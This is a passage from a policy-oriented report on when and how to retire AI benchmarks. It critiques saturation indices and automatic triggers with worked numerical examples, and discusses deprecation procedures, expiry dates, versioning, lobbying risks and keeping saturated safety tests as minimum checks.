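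Expert-built benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average, which makes the effect of who built a benchmark hard to separate from the effect of its age. Larger benchmarks were also less saturated, but this is partly because the formula for the saturation index gives a lower value when the margin of error is smaller, and more items make it smaller.

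### Why the index makes a poor trigger

The index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the random error in that gap. Write *s*₁ and *s*₅ for the two scores and *m* for the effective number of test items. The standard error of the gap is

*SE* = √[(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / *m*],

and the index is

exp(−*R*²), where *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / *SE*.

It is 1 when the two models tie and falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to the error. Akhtar and colleagues classify values of 0.7 or above as high.

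A statistician would normally set *m* to the number of items, *n*. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of *n* by default, because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand and they didn't want size to dominate the result. This choice can change the index from low to high. Suppose the best model scores 0.95 and the fifth-best 0.93 on 1,000 items. With the default, *m* is about 32, the standard error is 0.060 and *R* is 0.34, so the index is 0.89, which is high. With *m* set to 1,000, the standard error is 0.0106 and *R* is 1.88, so the index is 0.03, which is low.

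Even the second result is awkward, because the index is low although the models still count as statistically alike. Akhtar and colleagues treat two models as alike when *R* is at most 1.96.

The same thing happens with real benchmarks. The fourth column below gives the published values for five of them, and the last column gives the values recalculated with every item counted.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap, first to fifth (points) | Index, default | Index, all items |
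|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.01 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.01 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.01 |

A rule that retired every test at 0.7 would remove three of these under the default setting and at most one if all items were counted. Across the 60 benchmarks, counting all items barely changed the order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band out of five. The index can therefore help people decide which tests to review first. If it were used to retire tests automatically, the decisions would depend mostly on a setting that has no agreed value.

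Neither setting accounts for which items each model got right. If the model with 950 correct answers solved everything that the model with 930 did, plus 20 more, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. If they failed on entirely different items, the higher-scoring model got 70 items right that the other got wrong, and 50 wrong that the other got right, a difference that could easily be due to luck. Leaderboards usually publish only totals, so a rule based on those totals can't distinguish these cases.

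A more serious problem for safety tests is that an automatic rule could retire one that every model is failing. Akhtar and colleagues define saturation as models scoring both alike and close to the ceiling, but their index measures only whether the scores are alike. LiveBench has an index of 0.99, although the top models score only about 79% on it. If the five leading chatbots each gave unsafe answers to about a fifth of the prompts in a safety test, its index would also be near 1, and the rule would retire it.

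When scores are close to the maximum, the index's default setting can hide important differences between models. Suppose the best model gives one unsafe answer in 1,000 prompts and the fifth-best gives ten. The index is 0.79, which counts as highly saturated, even though the fifth-best model gives unsafe answers ten times as often.

### Other automatic rules

A simpler trigger uses the average score. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), which proposes a measure of how much AI could change industries, drops a capability benchmark in the next annual cycle once the top five models average above 90% on it. The old and new sets of benchmarks then run side by side for 90 days, and the index is scaled to prevent a jump in the series, as statisticians do when they change the basket of goods behind a consumer price index.

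This rule would at least keep a test that every model was failing, but it can fail to retire a broken one. The paper lists SWE-bench Verified, at 80%, as approaching the limit. If OpenAI's later audit was right about the test's faulty problems, a model that neither guesses nor remembers the answers can score at most about 83.6%. For the average to pass 90%, the models would also have to get at least about two-fifths of the faulty problems right by guessing or from memory.

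*Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the results that developers reported for 117 models to score 158 benchmarks on three qualities, weighted roughly equally. These are how well the benchmark separates models, how much room for improvement remains (including a projection 30 days ahead), and how many capable models developers have reported results for on that benchmark.

Including adoption in the index is questionable, because a test can then look healthier just because developers keep reporting it. When Zhu and colleagues removed adoption, benchmarks moved 11 places on average, and one moved 66. The index also has no component that measures whether a test's answers are right or whether the test measures what it is supposed to. Humanity's Last Exam ranked first despite FutureHouse's criticism of its answers. Several of the index's designers work at Alibaba, which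 develops models, so an outside body would need to check the data before using the index to retire tests.

A third approach never retires a test. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives each benchmark a weight in a combined score and automatically reduces that weight as the top models' results converge. This is sensible for choosing the most capable model, since a test on which the leaders tie can't show which is better. But it could hide a safety failure. If five top models refuse 99% of requests for help with a weapon and a sixth refuses 60%, the test's weight stays low because the top scorers still agree, so the sixth model's combined score falls only slightly.

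### A procedure for retiring benchmarks

San Joaquin and colleagues propose a procedure based on judgement. Building on earlier work about datasets, they list seven reasons to deprecate a benchmark:

- saturation
- contamination
- statistical bias, for example when a model can score well by always giving the most common answer
- a high rate of wrong labels
- an obsolete task
- assumptions that no longer hold
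- a change in what words or labels mean

They set no thresholds and expect people to build up precedents, as courts do with case law. The list is deliberately incomplete. It has no separate entry for a test that mostly measures something other than what it is meant to measure, such as a bias test whose scores reflect reasoning ability, and this gap matters for safety. The assumptions behind such a test may never have held, so it may be inaccurate to argue that they no longer hold.

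The procedure has three phases. Reviewers first assess the benchmark by tracking scores, reading published criticism and asking users what has gone wrong. They then write a report that gives the reasons for retiring it, a timetable, an alternative test and advice on how to interpret old results. Finally, they notify users, preferably through the channels where the benchmark first appeared, and mark it as deprecated in catalogues, much as journals mark retracted articles.

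A test can be retired in full or in part. An update may be enough when reviewers can remove leaked items or correct a few labels, but a test built on an obsolete task usually has to be retired entirely. Errors can also be concentrated in one section. San Joaquin and colleagues cite a review of MMLU that found errors in 57% of the virology questions it examined, against 6.49% for the whole test. Dropping the virology section and keeping the rest would have been reasonable, though virology is also the section most relevant to biological risk.

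Their sample report shows how hard it is to name a successor in advance. It describes real flaws in the original SWE-bench but uses fictional dates, with a partial deprecation announced in May 2025 and taking effect that November. It recommends SWE-bench Verified as the replacement. Users who followed this plan would have finished moving to Verified about three months before OpenAI abandoned it.

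San Joaquin and colleagues suggest that the EU's AI Office keep lists of deprecated benchmarks, starting with tests of dangerous abilities. The office would review the benchmarks in common use, consult experts, publish a report on each one it listed and notify the member states' authorities. Developers selling models in the EU would then have to update their model cards by a deadline. The office could leave less urgent or more specialised subjects to accredited outsiders.

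### Dates, versions and fresh items

*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) recommends an expiry date for benchmarks whose authors can't publish how they generated the items. It says these authors should name a date after which scores are no longer comparable, and tell users to assume that the test will degrade. An expiry date needs no reviewers and is hard to lobby against once the authors have set it.

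Nobody knows in advance the right date to retire a test. By Akhtar and colleagues' figures, a two-year limit would have kept many recent benchmarks that were already saturated and removed the 45% of benchmarks over five years old that were not saturated. A date makes more sense as a deadline for review. If nobody renews the test by then, users can take that as a sign that nobody is maintaining it, as is usual for the safety benchmarks whose authors Li and colleagues interviewed.

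Version numbers take even less effort. San Joaquin and colleagues want each version of a benchmark to have a permanent identifier, and they want anyone reporting a score to give the version beside the benchmark's name. This prevents false comparisons between an old test and a corrected one, but a developer can keep reporting version 1 as long as readers accept it.

Refreshing a test's items makes models less likely to have trained on them, but it doesn't guarantee that the test will separate the leading models. LiveBench's maintainers add new questions every month, and it still had an index of 0.99. LiveCodeBench, which also adds new problems, had an index of 0.77 under the default setting, though that index falls almost to zero when all items are counted. Hiding the items has a similar limit, since developers can learn what kind of question a test contains without seeing the questions.

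New prompts can also change a model's score when the model hasn't changed. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 4% of a test's 400 prompts. The maintainers replace half of the prompts with harder ones, on which the model is unsafe 8% of the time. The model's score rises to 6%, and readers may think it has become less safe. If the maintainers also report the score on the 200 prompts they kept, readers can see that it is still 4%. But the kept prompts are the most likely to have leaked, so the maintainers eventually have to replace them too.

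### Who may retire someone else's test?

A benchmark's developers know it best, but they may have run out of money or moved on to other work. San Joaquin and colleagues describe a university group that can no longer maintain a test of whether models help people make controlled chemicals. A government institute asks the group to deprecate the test, waits for a fixed period and then lists the test as deprecated. In an urgent case, the institute lists the test first, and the group can appeal by offering a corrected version.

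Competitors have a less obvious right to call for a test's retirement. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Pro, a test built by Scale AI, and called on others to drop it. OpenAI made the announcement as it released a new model. Its evidence may be sound, but a company that competes on a test shouldn't decide when the test ends. Such a company could submit its evidence to reviewers who don't sell models.

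Developers with good scores could lobby these reviewers to call a test's flaws minor, while those with bad scores could lobby them to call the flaws fatal. San Joaquin and colleagues recommend an appeals process with a timetable and a board of independent experts, but developers can misuse appeals. If a test stays in use during an appeal, a developer gains by contesting its retirement even with a weak case, because it can release another model with the old score in the meantime. If any complaint suspends the test, rivals can remove it by filing one.

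A numerical trigger for retiring a safety test limits lobbying but gives developers another way to interfere. If a test were retired once the top five models passed 90% of it, developers could train their models on its style of prompt until they met that threshold. The test would then be retired just when it had become important to check whether the training worked on other kinds of prompts. The rule would also have to specify whether one company can supply several of the five models.

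San Joaquin and colleagues suggest that authorities could penalize developers who test models on deprecated benchmarks by keeping those models off the market. But running an outdated test harms nobody if the developer also runs a good one. Regulators could instead refuse to count the old result as evidence of safety.

Disclosing a test's condition requires less authority than retiring the test. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) proposes that companies using benchmark scores to claim compliance disclose the test's age, whether it is saturated, whether anyone has checked it for contamination and when its maintainers last substantially updated it. The paper acknowledges that transparency is a weak tool, but outsiders could use the information to challenge a company's compliance claim without waiting for someone to retire the test.

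### Keeping a saturated safety test as a minimum

Once every leading model passes a capability test, the test is of little further use, but a safety test may still be useful because the aim is for every model to pass. Akhtar and colleagues point out that such saturation can be good news if the test is valid and the models have actually mastered the task.

Suppose five leading models each give at most one unsafe answer to a test's 400 prompts, so the test can't rank them. A company then adapts one of them for customer service and accidentally weakens its safeguards, and the adapted model gives 40 unsafe answers. The old test easily detects this change, and fully retiring it would remove that check.

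Zhu and colleagues would demote saturated benchmarks to "basic sanity checks", which is better than deleting them. San Joaquin and colleagues allow authorised use of deprecated benchmarks for research, archives and legal investigations, but a test kept as a minimum check would need a separate status. A retirement notice could state that developers should still run the test and investigate failures, but may no longer advertise a pass or use the score to compare models. Contamination would make the test less useful even as a minimum check, so someone would still have to add new prompts.

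### Rules already in force

A rule of this kind already exists for datasets. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, adopted a code of ethics in April 2023 (Bengio, Luccioni and Raji, 2023, *Announcing the NeurIPS Code of Ethics*). Under the code, researchers should not use a dataset that its original author has taken down, except to audit or criticise it, and the code refers them to a list of deprecated datasets.

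The rule works only if a benchmark's authors act first, so it doesn't help when they have abandoned a flawed benchmark or still defend it. A conference also has little influence over developers' system cards.

Government guidance from July 2026 relies on each evaluator's judgement. NAAIMES advises outside evaluators of the most capable models to pay special attention to whether a test is saturated before they choose it. Under this advice, one evaluator may drop a test that another keeps using. Both would drop the same tests if they followed the deprecation lists that San Joaquin and colleagues designed for the AI Office, but the lists are a proposal from a 2025 paper, and the office would have to decide to maintain them.
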